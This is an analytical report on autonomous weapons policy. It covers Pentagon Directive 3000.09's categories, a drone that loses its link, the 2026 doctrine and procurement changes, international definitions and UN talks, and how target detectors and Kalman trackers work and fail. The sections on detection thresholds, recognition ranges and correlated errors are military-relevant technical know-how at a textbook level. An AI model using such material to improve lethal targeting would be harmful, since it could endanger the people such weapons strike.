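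Before a weapon is fielded, the officials want evidence instead of plans. The tests must include realistic conditions and possible enemy action, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that testing missed.

The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, along with jamming, decoys and software errors. It requires failures to be minimised rather than eliminated. This means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, since a weapon could avoid every mistake by never firing. The directive does not set a numerical threshold for "acceptable".

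A weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those in the original review. A drone approved for use over open farmland would arguably need another review before it could search for targets in a town. This is close to how the car industry ties an automation level to specific conditions, although someone still has to judge which changes are substantial.

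The senior review is not required until a system is about to enter formal development. In a major programme, that stage begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering, and in others it begins after the preliminary design review. A company can therefore build and fly a prototype before any senior official has reviewed it, and tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. If the military need is urgent, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the law of war or the general rule on human judgment.

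### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack, although many people interpret it that way.

Human judgment means broader involvement in how, when, where and why the forces use a weapon, and does not require manual control or a human in the loop, the Congressional Research Service explained in March 2026. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy when the department revised the directive, has likewise described the policy as neither banning autonomous weapons nor requiring a human in the loop.

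A commander could therefore study the farmland in the example mission, conclude that every armoured vehicle there belongs to the enemy, set a time limit and launch the drone. The commander would be exercising human judgment, but before the drone found anything, so the judgment would be only as good as the commander's forecast. If friendly troops captured a tank there after the launch, no one would have judged whether to attack it.

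The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the US said that the right level of judgment changes with the environment where a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship and a drone searching farmland need different kinds of oversight. It also means that an outsider can't easily show that a weapon has too little oversight.

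Many campaigners instead want "meaningful human control", a standard that is stronger but also ambiguous. When the first version of the directive appeared, Human Rights Watch objected that officials could waive its requirements and that the department could change its own policy at any time. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for a legally binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

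A smaller complaint is that the 2023 definition refers to "an operator", whereas the 2012 definition referred to "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* recorded at the time. The change probably means little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

Whether the United States uses such weapons in attack is less clear. According to Just Security's reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. No reports contradict this, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed it. The directive's text supports a narrower conclusion, that such a weapon could enter service after two approvals or a waiver.

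### The example drone when its link fails

The example drone's category depends on when it loses its link and what it does next.

| What happens | Who selected the target | Category of that action |
|---|---|---|
| The link holds and the operator approves an attack | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
| The operator chooses a vehicle, the link fails, and the drone completes its dive | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
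| The link fails during the search and the drone turns back | Nobody | No engagement to classify |
| The link fails during the search and the drone attacks a vehicle it finds | Drone | Autonomous and unsupervised |
| The operator chooses a column of tanks, the link fails, and the drone hunts the scattered tanks | Operator at first, then arguably the drone | Unclear |

Some of these rows correspond to real weapons. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final groups of targets and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, according to Just Security. The American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, could pursue a target its operator had already chosen. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is closer to the fourth row. It detects and attacks enemy radars without needing an operator to choose which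 one.

Between the first row and the fourth, the drone switches from semi-autonomous to autonomous operation in flight while running the same software. An outside observer can't see the change, because the drone flies the same search pattern over the same fields.

The approval process, however, applies to the weapon as a whole. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior review. If the makers and the army intend the drone to attack on its own after losing its link, it counts as an autonomous weapon for approval, even if the link never fails. The drone also can't use the exemptions for supervised weapons, because it is used to attack and its operator can't intervene once the link is lost.

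If the army buys the same drone but forbids independent attacks and locks the mode that allows them, the drone can be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. If the commander intends a person to select every target, the rule about stopping or asking the operator means that a drone without a link must break off, because it cannot ask. If the commander has authorised the drone to search the area for half an hour without further contact, continuing is consistent with that intention, but the weapon should have gone through the senior review.

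The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence, so readers have to infer the same result from the definitions. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing site, called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". That is a fair description of the changes to the categories, but the 2012 version was clearer about lost communications.

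In the second row of the table, a person chose the vehicle. If its crew climbs out with their hands up after the link has failed, the drone continues its dive and nobody can stop it. The whole engagement is still classified as semi-autonomous, and the category does not reflect that the situation changed after the operator's decision.

### The unfinished revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the aim was to keep pace with rapidly changing AI. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new text should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. Commanders at every level remain personally accountable.

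The update was due on 3 September. Just Security described it as still pending in July, and no new version had come to light by early December. The public record does not show whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it. The 2023 text is the latest known version, so there is no known change to the categories or the senior review.

One proposal for the revision, from Just Security, would keep the existing definitions but state how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, which would help with the scattered tanks. Another, from CSIS, would widen the definition. CSIS considers the present definition sound in principle because it depends on who selects and engages targets, but says people apply it only to the drone or missile that strikes the target. Software at a headquarters can also combine sensor data, choose targets and assign weapons to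 them, and CSIS expects it will soon do so without a human in the loop.

CSIS would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or running as command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The case for this definition is strong where software passes targets directly to weapons. If a headquarters program picks a tank and a simple drone flies to it, inspecting only the drone would miss how the target was chosen. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it is debatable whether it covers the headquarters program.

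The limits of this category are hard to set. CSIS also says that any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive, a much broader standard than its own definition. A program that plans fuel deliveries could meet it. Software that only recommends targets is also hard to classify. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian report, cautions against automatically equating the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel, which help identify targets, with weapons that decide and attack without human intervention. However, the people who approve such recommendations may do so automatically.

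Congress could settle some of this by law. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year provides for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command would have its own budget line, dedicated careers and authority over operational tests. The provision mainly concerns organisation, but the authority over tests could matter for the directive, which relies on a separate Pentagon testing office to set standards and judge whether weapons meet them. In October 2026 only the Senate's text included the provision, and its place in the final law was uncertain. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is pursuing a similar command of its own, the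 Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's reply

Directive 3000.09 governs how the department develops and approves weapons, while joint targeting doctrine covers the procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at in combat. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the unpublished document and described it in June, in a report carried by NDTV.

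According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. The chapter envisions a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says US forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries. Under the directive's definitions, letting AI initiate actions with human monitoring would be a move from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised weapons, at least when the action is an attack.

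A chapter about the future does not authorise anyone to field such a weapon now, and the directive's reviews still apply. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, mentions serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war whatever automated tools they use. Still, the doctrine treats supervision after initiation as a likely next stage, a notable change in what planners are preparing for.

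The Joint Staff said the revision came out of a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and forecasts. A Pentagon official was firmer, telling Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets.

The official's reply goes further than the directive. It may accurately describe current practice, but the written policy doesn't require a human in the loop, and the official did not define a "critical" decision. The second part of the reply is true only if "AI technologies" excludes the older, rule-based software in ships' close-in guns, which already select and strike targets.

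Such terms had already caused trouble that year. The AI company Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that AI was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive called "fully autonomous weapons". The directive has no category with that name. It defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include a supervised gun on a warship, which is probably not what most people mean by the phrase.

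### British, NATO, Chinese and Red Cross definitions

The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Governments and organisations have written their own definitions, which differ mostly in how much a machine must be able to do to count as such a weapon.

British doctrine for unmanned aircraft from 2017 defined autonomy unusually narrowly. An autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent and direction, and choose a course of action based on that understanding and its perception of its surroundings. A machine that followed predefined rules was only automated. In 2018, a House of Lords committee complained that this was out of step with the definitions most other governments used. The difference mattered because Britain had also said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, and under its own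 definition that commitment excluded very few weapons that anyone could build.

NATO defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to achieve goals within set parameters, using acquired knowledge and a developing awareness of the situation. Its course of action may be unpredictable. Unlike the American definition, NATO's covers systems in general and does not mention targets.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that could exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a state could support a ban on it without giving up much. In 2022 China suggested separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones.

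The definitions give different answers for the example drone when it loses its link and attacks a vehicle that it has found by itself.

| Definition | What makes a weapon or system autonomous | Does the drone qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes |
| Red Cross | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
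| NATO | Decides and acts towards goals, using knowledge and awareness of the situation | Arguably, though its awareness is slight |
| Britain, 2017 | Understands higher-level intent | No |
| China, 2018 | All five characteristics, including indiscriminate killing and learning | No, because it attacks only certain vehicles and doesn't learn |

The American and Red Cross definitions depend on whether a person selected the target, which can be observed. This makes them more useful for classifying weapons than the British test, since engineers have no settled way to establish whether software understands an intention. But the British test did account for the purpose of an order, which the other definitions leave out. For example, a commander who orders an attack on armoured vehicles wants to weaken the enemy, and a system that understood this would not attack a tank already captured from the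 enemy.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as incendiary munitions, mines and blinding lasers, but autonomous weapons have no protocol yet. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media. The report contains elements for a possible international instrument but does not decide its legal form.

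The treaty's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, but the conference decides by consensus, so a few objections blocked a mandate to negotiate one. Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules either, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Guardian and Associated Press coverage.

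The conference agreed to two more years of work. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate sets out no clear path to a binding instrument.

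The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. The proposal defines autonomous weapons broadly, then sorts them by what they attack and how well people can foresee their effects. The example drone hunts vehicles, so it might only face restrictions. But like the radar-hunting weapon in the Red Cross's example, it can be reliable without being predictable, so states could decide to ban it.

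## How autonomy levels enter procurement

An army that wants to buy a drone can't wait for governments to agree on a definition of autonomy. It writes a requirement describing what it needs, signs a contract obliging a supplier to deliver it, and at acceptance checks the product and decides whether to take it and pay. A claim about autonomy can go through all three stages without anyone establishing what it means.

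Suppose the requirement for the example drone reads "the system shall be fully autonomous". A supplier offers a drone with "level 5 autonomy", the highest level on the supplier's own scale, and an official copies both phrases into the contract. In the acceptance test, the drone takes off in clear weather, finds a tank parked in an empty field and hits it without anyone touching the controls. The army has little basis for refusing it. If the drone later attacks a tractor in fog, the supplier can point out that it still acted fully autonomously, as the contract requires.

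### Why nobody can test "fully autonomous"

The phrase does not name a function, so the supplier may mean flight while the army means the choice of targets. It also leaves out the operating conditions. Taken literally, it means the system works in every place and season and against every enemy, which no finite number of trials could confirm. A looser reading lets the supplier blame any failure on conditions it never promised to handle.

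Even if the phrase specified a function and conditions, it would describe how independently a drone operates, not how well, so a drone that struck the wrong vehicle without help would still comply.

An autonomy level is easier to test if the contract names the scale and the function. For example, a tester can check "level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, for the decision to attack" by withholding approval and watching whether the drone attacks anyway. But this test would only show who makes the decision, and the army also wants to know whether the drone can find a tank.

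### A testable requirement for the example drone

Suppose the army wants a drone that never chooses a target by itself. A testable requirement could look like this, with illustrative figures.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Search an area of up to 50 square kilometres, identify armoured vehicles and propose them to the operator; after approval, track and strike the approved vehicle |
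| Operating conditions | Open farmland in daylight; visibility of at least 5 km; wind up to 10 metres per second; vehicles parked or moving; enemy may jam radio and satellite navigation |
| Success rate | Propose at least 90% of the armoured vehicles that come within 1 km and in view of the camera; hit at least 85% of approved vehicles |
| Permitted error | Propose at most 0.5% of the other vehicles in view; never dive at a vehicle that the operator has not approved |
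| Loss of the link | Before approval: fly home after 10 seconds without a signal. After approval: complete the attack, but break off and disarm the warhead if the camera loses the vehicle for more than 2 seconds |
| Software changes | The army's programme office approves every new version; a change to target recognition or to behaviour on link loss requires a new acceptance test; units in the field may load only maps and search areas |

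A requirement has to state both the success rate and the permitted error, because a drone could find 100% of the tanks by proposing every vehicle it saw, or avoid all false proposals by proposing nothing.

The permitted error is also less strict than it looks. If the drone passes 10 tanks and 400 tractors, cars and lorries, it will on average propose 9 tanks and 2 other vehicles, so about 18% of its proposals will be wrong. If it passes only 2 tanks and the same 400 other vehicles, it will on average propose 1.8 tanks and still 2 other vehicles, so more than half will be wrong. The drone meets the requirement in both cases, so an army that cares about the operator's experience might also limit the number of false proposals per flight.

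No test can prove that the drone will never dive at an unapproved vehicle, but under this requirement a single such dive means it fails. The rule for losing the link is easier to check, because a tester can switch off the radio at chosen moments. An army worried about a crew surrendering during the dive could add a maximum time between approval and impact, such as fifteen seconds.

The last row prevents a supplier from passing the test with one version of the software and delivering another. The Pentagon's senior review would not catch such a change, because a drone that attacks only what its operator selects is exempt from that review. The contract therefore has to specify which changes require new tests.

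Once the requirement includes all six elements, "level 5 for the decision to attack" summarises it accurately but adds nothing. The requirement still doesn't cover the captured tank. The drone would correctly recognise an armoured vehicle and propose it as a target, and a tester would record a success. The army could add that the drone must not propose vehicles in friendly hands, but it would also have to say how the drone could identify them. A marking on the turret or a radio beacon might work, but a tank captured that morning may have neither.

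### Software sold separately from the aircraft

The requirement above covers the drone as one product, but buyers increasingly purchase the vehicle and its autonomy separately. The clearest American example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that will fly with crewed fighters. The U.S. Air Force's June 2026 announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, describes the approach as "software sold separately".

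The Air Force ordered the first aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril. It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000. Under separate contracts, it chose six companies that may supply "mission autonomy", the software that flies the mission. Anduril and General Atomics are among the six, so each could build aircraft that run a competitor's software.

Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, three of the six companies, also won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force intends to select a primary supplier by summer 2027, but it can license software from any of the six over six years.

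This arrangement depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for the interface between autonomy software and aircraft. The standard lets the software move from one type of aircraft to another, and the Air Force has published it openly, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business. The aircraft keeps its own safety-critical flight software, which engineers don't have to change when they update the mission software. The main commercial purpose is to avoid "vendor lock", in which a buyer has to keep returning to the company that built the original system.

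Flight tests provide reasonable evidence that the interface works. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes tests with Collins software on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on Anduril's. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a web page that presents the standard to industry, lists a flight in which Anduril's jet switched mid-flight from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own. It also lists a flight of more than four hours in which the General Atomics aircraft carried out commands from a person on the ground.

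These flights show that different companies' software can control the same aircraft, but not that the software performs equally well on every aircraft. If the example drone's recognition software were moved to an aircraft with a weaker camera, it might find far fewer tanks at one kilometre. An autonomy level or success rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of software, sensors and vehicle. According to Open Arsenal's page, forces will be able to swap software between aircraft in hours instead of months. But if repeating the tests takes months, the force will save little time unless it skips them.

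The payment terms are closer to the worked requirement. The Air Force will pay the whole licence fee only if a company provides a combat capability that matches operators' needs and feedback. Payment therefore depends on usefulness rather than an autonomy level, and the announcement gives the aircraft no numbered level, calling them only "semi-autonomous". The contracts may contain precise thresholds, but the public terms do not, so under those terms a company and a dissatisfied squadron could disagree about whether the capability qualifies for the full fee.

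### Ukraine's market in modules

Ukraine separates software from vehicles more simply. Its companies sell modules that manufacturers add to existing machines. Each module is a small chip with software already installed, sometimes with a camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews, reports that these modules fit cheap attack drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles.

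A module usually provides one or a few functions, such as recognising targets or steering the drone over the last stretch of its flight. The Ukrainian authorities classify modules as separate components, register them in line with NATO standards and issue guidelines for their integration and use. The forces can then buy a module without first approving a whole new drone.

Ukrainian authorities built this market without autonomy levels. When CSIS studied Ukraine, the country had no formal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon, and officials often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". They sorted drones by structure, payload and propeller diameter, which a buyer can check by inspecting and measuring the drone.

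In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that the country built that year. The purchases were small at first, but Ukraine's experience is some evidence that a force can buy autonomy function by function before it agrees on what "autonomy" means. Its forces also get results from the front quickly, so a vague specification does less harm than it would in a peacetime army that stores its drones for years.

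### The American reorganisation of 2026

In the United States, the offices that buy autonomous systems have changed faster than the definitions of autonomy. On 29 June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put most drone programmes under one manager through a memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, issued under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and oversees small and medium drones, robot boats, ground robots and defences against drones. Software for autonomy and swarming is listed as a separate category alongside the vehicles.

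The largest programmes, including CCA, stay with the military services, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). For the rest, the manager sets technical and safety standards, decides whether a programme advances and when a system is ready for mass production, and can stop a system from reaching the forces. Within 120 days of appointment, the manager must prepare a plan that includes criteria for "production gates", the checks a system passes before mass production.

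The memo contains no autonomy levels and leaves autonomy policy to the under secretary for policy, who must coordinate with the new manager. Requirements for what a system must do are probably better placed in the production criteria than in a policy document, because a company that fails the criteria doesn't get its order.

However, the same office that has to deliver drones quickly also oversees their operational tests. Hegseth cut a separate testing office from 126 civilian posts to 30 in 2025. That office now oversees only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying route, according to a Government Accountability Office report cited by Military Times. Without independent checks, a well-written requirement does much less to ensure that the product meets it.

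On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned headquarters under a four-star officer, and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for it. Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead the project, which will try out what Hegseth called "warfighting acquisition". Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes this as rapid cycles of development in which soldiers, engineers and companies work together, with decisions and money closer to frontline units. The forces will use exercises and, where possible, combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity.

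West and Strasiser repeated the point in a letter of 19 October, promising that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they also want commanders in the Pacific and in Europe to choose different mixes of systems, which is sensible because performance depends on conditions.

Evidence from exercises and combat is better than a brochure. But if nobody records the weather, the jamming and the number of civilian vehicles nearby, a buyer can't tell from a success in combat where else the drone would succeed, just as they can't tell from an autonomy level.

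The project's next deadlines come from a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained and reported on 2 December.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers over acquisition and its other service-like powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
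| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start work in a basic form |

The president can create the command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Its special budget and buying powers may need new legislation, according to National Law Review. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo.

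Public accounts of the September and November memos do not mention autonomy levels either. The reorganisation sorts systems by size, where they operate and who pays for them. It does not define "autonomous", although more commands and programmes now have the word in their names. For example, the Army issued guidance on 1 October that calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. "Fires" means artillery, rockets and missiles, so a company could reasonably offer either a launcher that drives itself into position or one that picks its own targets.

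### Stretched claims and shared definitions

Companies have an incentive to use the word "autonomous" loosely. Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, complain that vendors apply it to everything from advanced autopilots to fully independent systems. They want the Pentagon to set shared definitions because it can't make informed choices between suppliers without them.

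Randy Yamada and Tom Schaefer are vice presidents at the contractor Booz Allen and at Shield AI, respectively, and both acknowledge a commercial interest. Shield AI, which later won funding in the CCA software competition, benefits in particular from common standards because they allow it to sell software for aircraft that other companies build. Their proposed standards therefore deserve careful scrutiny, but other sources support their complaint.

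*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI on the Ukrainian front mostly performs narrow functions, such as tracking and terminal guidance, while people keep control of lethal decisions. CSIS, in its paper on redefining autonomous weapons, dismisses much of the talk about autonomy as "marketing noise". It says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, one that could take a goal, plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it, although Russia's V2U has come closest. The Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks radars by itself, meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but would fall short of this one, so people who agree on what a product does could still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

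A common definition of autonomy is most useful when several offices buy similar systems. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) announced a separate manager for the service's robotic systems, and the Army is creating an acquisition executive for autonomy. If each office defines autonomy differently, a company can sell the same autopilot as "autonomous" to one and as "pilot assistance" to another, making the prices hard to compare.

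But fixing a definition early also has drawbacks. The Pentagon must now review its autonomy directive every year, while the CCA software contract runs for six years, so a definition written into such a contract could be out of date long before the contract ends. Official definitions also favour companies whose products already fit them. Developing a definition can also take years, as it did in NIST's workshops.

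Yamada and Schaefer's analogy between autonomy and the USB port suggests a simpler solution. USB let computers connect to printers and scanners from many manufacturers by standardising the connection, without anyone having to agree on what makes a good printer. A-GRA does something similar for aircraft, and Yamada and Schaefer want a common standard for the messages that give autonomous systems their tasks.

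Buyers could also define a few measurable terms, such as "approval", "loss of link" and "human intervention". They would have to decide whether watching the video counts as human intervention, which NIST's group left open. These terms should stay useful as the software improves. Buyers can leave the meaning of "autonomous" open for longer if no payment or approval depends on the word alone.

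## Detection and tracking

Detection and tracking are the parts of an engagement that a buyer can most easily define in measurable terms. A vehicle is either in the picture or not, and the drone either keeps track of it or loses it. Textbooks cover the basic methods for both, which are very good at removing random errors but much less effective against errors that repeat from one frame to the next. Many of the failures reported from the field look like repeated errors.

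### How a detector scores an image

A detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a score between 0 and 1. Most modern detectors are neural networks, programs with very many adjustable values. People draw boxes around the vehicles in thousands of pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the network's boxes roughly match the human ones. The network can then produce scored boxes for pictures that nobody has labelled.

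Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector reports an object. Suppose the example drone has four objects in view.

| Object | Score for "tank" | Reported at a threshold of 0.5 | Reported at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| Tank half hidden by trees | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| Tractor | 0.61 | Yes | No |
| Barn | 0.08 | No | No |

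With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds both tanks but also reports the tractor, while raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the tractor but misses the hidden tank. No threshold gets all four objects right, because the tractor scores higher than the hidden tank. Changing the threshold exchanges misses for false alarms, and reducing both requires a better network, a better camera or a closer view.

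Testers therefore report both recall, the share of real tanks that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 gives 100% recall and 67% precision, while a threshold of 0.7 gives 50% recall and 100% precision.

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being right only if someone has checked that about 80% of the boxes with that score are correct, and the check holds only for similar pictures. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, claims that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, according to the early 2026 Euromaidan Press article *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. In his demonstration, each vehicle had a percentage above it, with lower percentages for vehicles further in the background. These appear to be scores, so a buyer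 can't tell from them how often the model is right.

Detection is harder at long range because a distant vehicle covers little of the image. A tank that is 40 pixels wide at 500 metres is 20 pixels wide at one kilometre and covers a quarter as much of the image. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels in size.

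Estimates of the usable recognition range differ widely. An interview-based CSIS study of Ukraine from early 2025 reported that the range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. FPV drones are small, cheap attack drones that pilots fly by live video. Better cameras on some drones could explain part of the gap, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat one kilometre as typical.

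### How a tracker keeps hold of an object

A detector treats each frame separately, and a tracker connects the frames by repeatedly predicting where the object should be now, measuring where it appears to be, and correcting the prediction. The standard way to make the correction is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

Suppose a vehicle is driving along a straight road. The tracker predicts that it has gone 100 metres, with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so a typical error is two metres. The camera then measures 105 metres, with a variance of 1, or a typical error of one metre. The filter calculates a gain, which determines how far to move from the prediction towards the measurement:

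gain = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + measurement variance) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

The new estimate therefore moves 80% of the way:

new estimate = 100 + 0.8 × (105 − 100) = 104 metres

The variance falls too:

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The combined estimate has a lower variance than either the prediction or the measurement, so even a poor prediction is worth combining with a good measurement.

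The vehicle may brake or speed up before the next frame, so each new prediction is less certain than the last estimate. If this uncertainty adds 1 to the variance, the variance rises from 0.8 to 1.8, and the next measurement reduces it to about 0.64. If trees then hide the vehicle for five frames, no measurements correct the predictions, and the variance climbs to about 5.6, a typical error of 2.4 metres. When the vehicle reappears, the tracker has to accept detections from a wider area.

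Real trackers estimate speed as well as position, usually in two or three dimensions, but the principle is the same. They also have to determine which detection came from the vehicle they are following. A simple tracker uses the detection closest to its prediction. If that detection came from a different vehicle, the filter moves its estimate onto the wrong object and reduces the variance just as it would for the right one. A low variance therefore isn't evidence that the tracker is following the right vehicle.

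### Why these tasks are tractable

Engineers can improve detection and tracking steadily because they can agree on what counts as success. Two people looking at a clear picture will nearly always agree on whether it contains a tank and roughly where the tank is. Labeling most such pictures takes seconds and requires no legal or tactical judgment.

Each label costs little, but a detector needs many. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Project Maven, the US military's main programme for recognising objects in imagery. Experts told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling footage can be one of the most expensive parts of development. A developer with enough money and time can still solve this problem.

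Developers can also retrain detection software quickly. Ukraine's Zvook system uses microphones to recognise drones, missiles and aircraft by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train the software, and then they update all the sensors remotely, CSIS reports.

A tracker also gets feedback with every frame, because each new measurement tests the last prediction. At 25 frames a second, that is 1,500 tests a minute. Engineers can replay the footage to find the frame where the tracker began to drift.

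Repetition also helps because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose a detector is right in 90% of frames, and an error in one frame makes an error in the next no more likely. It will then be right in at least six of ten frames about 99.8% of the time, so a majority vote over less than half a second of video reduces the error rate from one in ten to about one in 600.

Position estimates improve in a similar way. If the vehicle is parked, the prediction doesn't become less certain between frames, so ten measurements from the same camera, each with a variance of 1, reduce a starting variance of 4 to about 0.1. The typical error falls from two metres to about 30 centimetres.

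### When every frame is wrong in the same way

Consecutive frames are rarely independent. In the 0.4 seconds that ten frames take, the light, the weather and the background barely change. A detector that misses a tank under a snow-covered net in one frame will probably miss it in the next nine.

Suppose 2% of scenes defeat the detector in every frame, and in the other 98% it is right in 90% of frames, as before. A ten-frame vote fails in about 0.16% of the ordinary scenes and in all of the difficult ones:

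miss rate = 0.98 × 0.16% + 2% ≈ 2.2%

With a hundred frames, the failures in ordinary scenes practically disappear, but the miss rate is still 2%. More frames cannot bring it lower, because every vote in the difficult scenes is wrong.

A tester who counts individual frames could easily overlook this, because the detector is now right in 88.2% of them, which looks almost as good as 90%. If the tester assumed that errors were independent, they would calculate a miss rate of about 0.3% for the ten-frame vote, roughly a sixth of the real one. Tests therefore need many different scenes, since a thousand frames of one tank in one field provide little more evidence than a few frames would.

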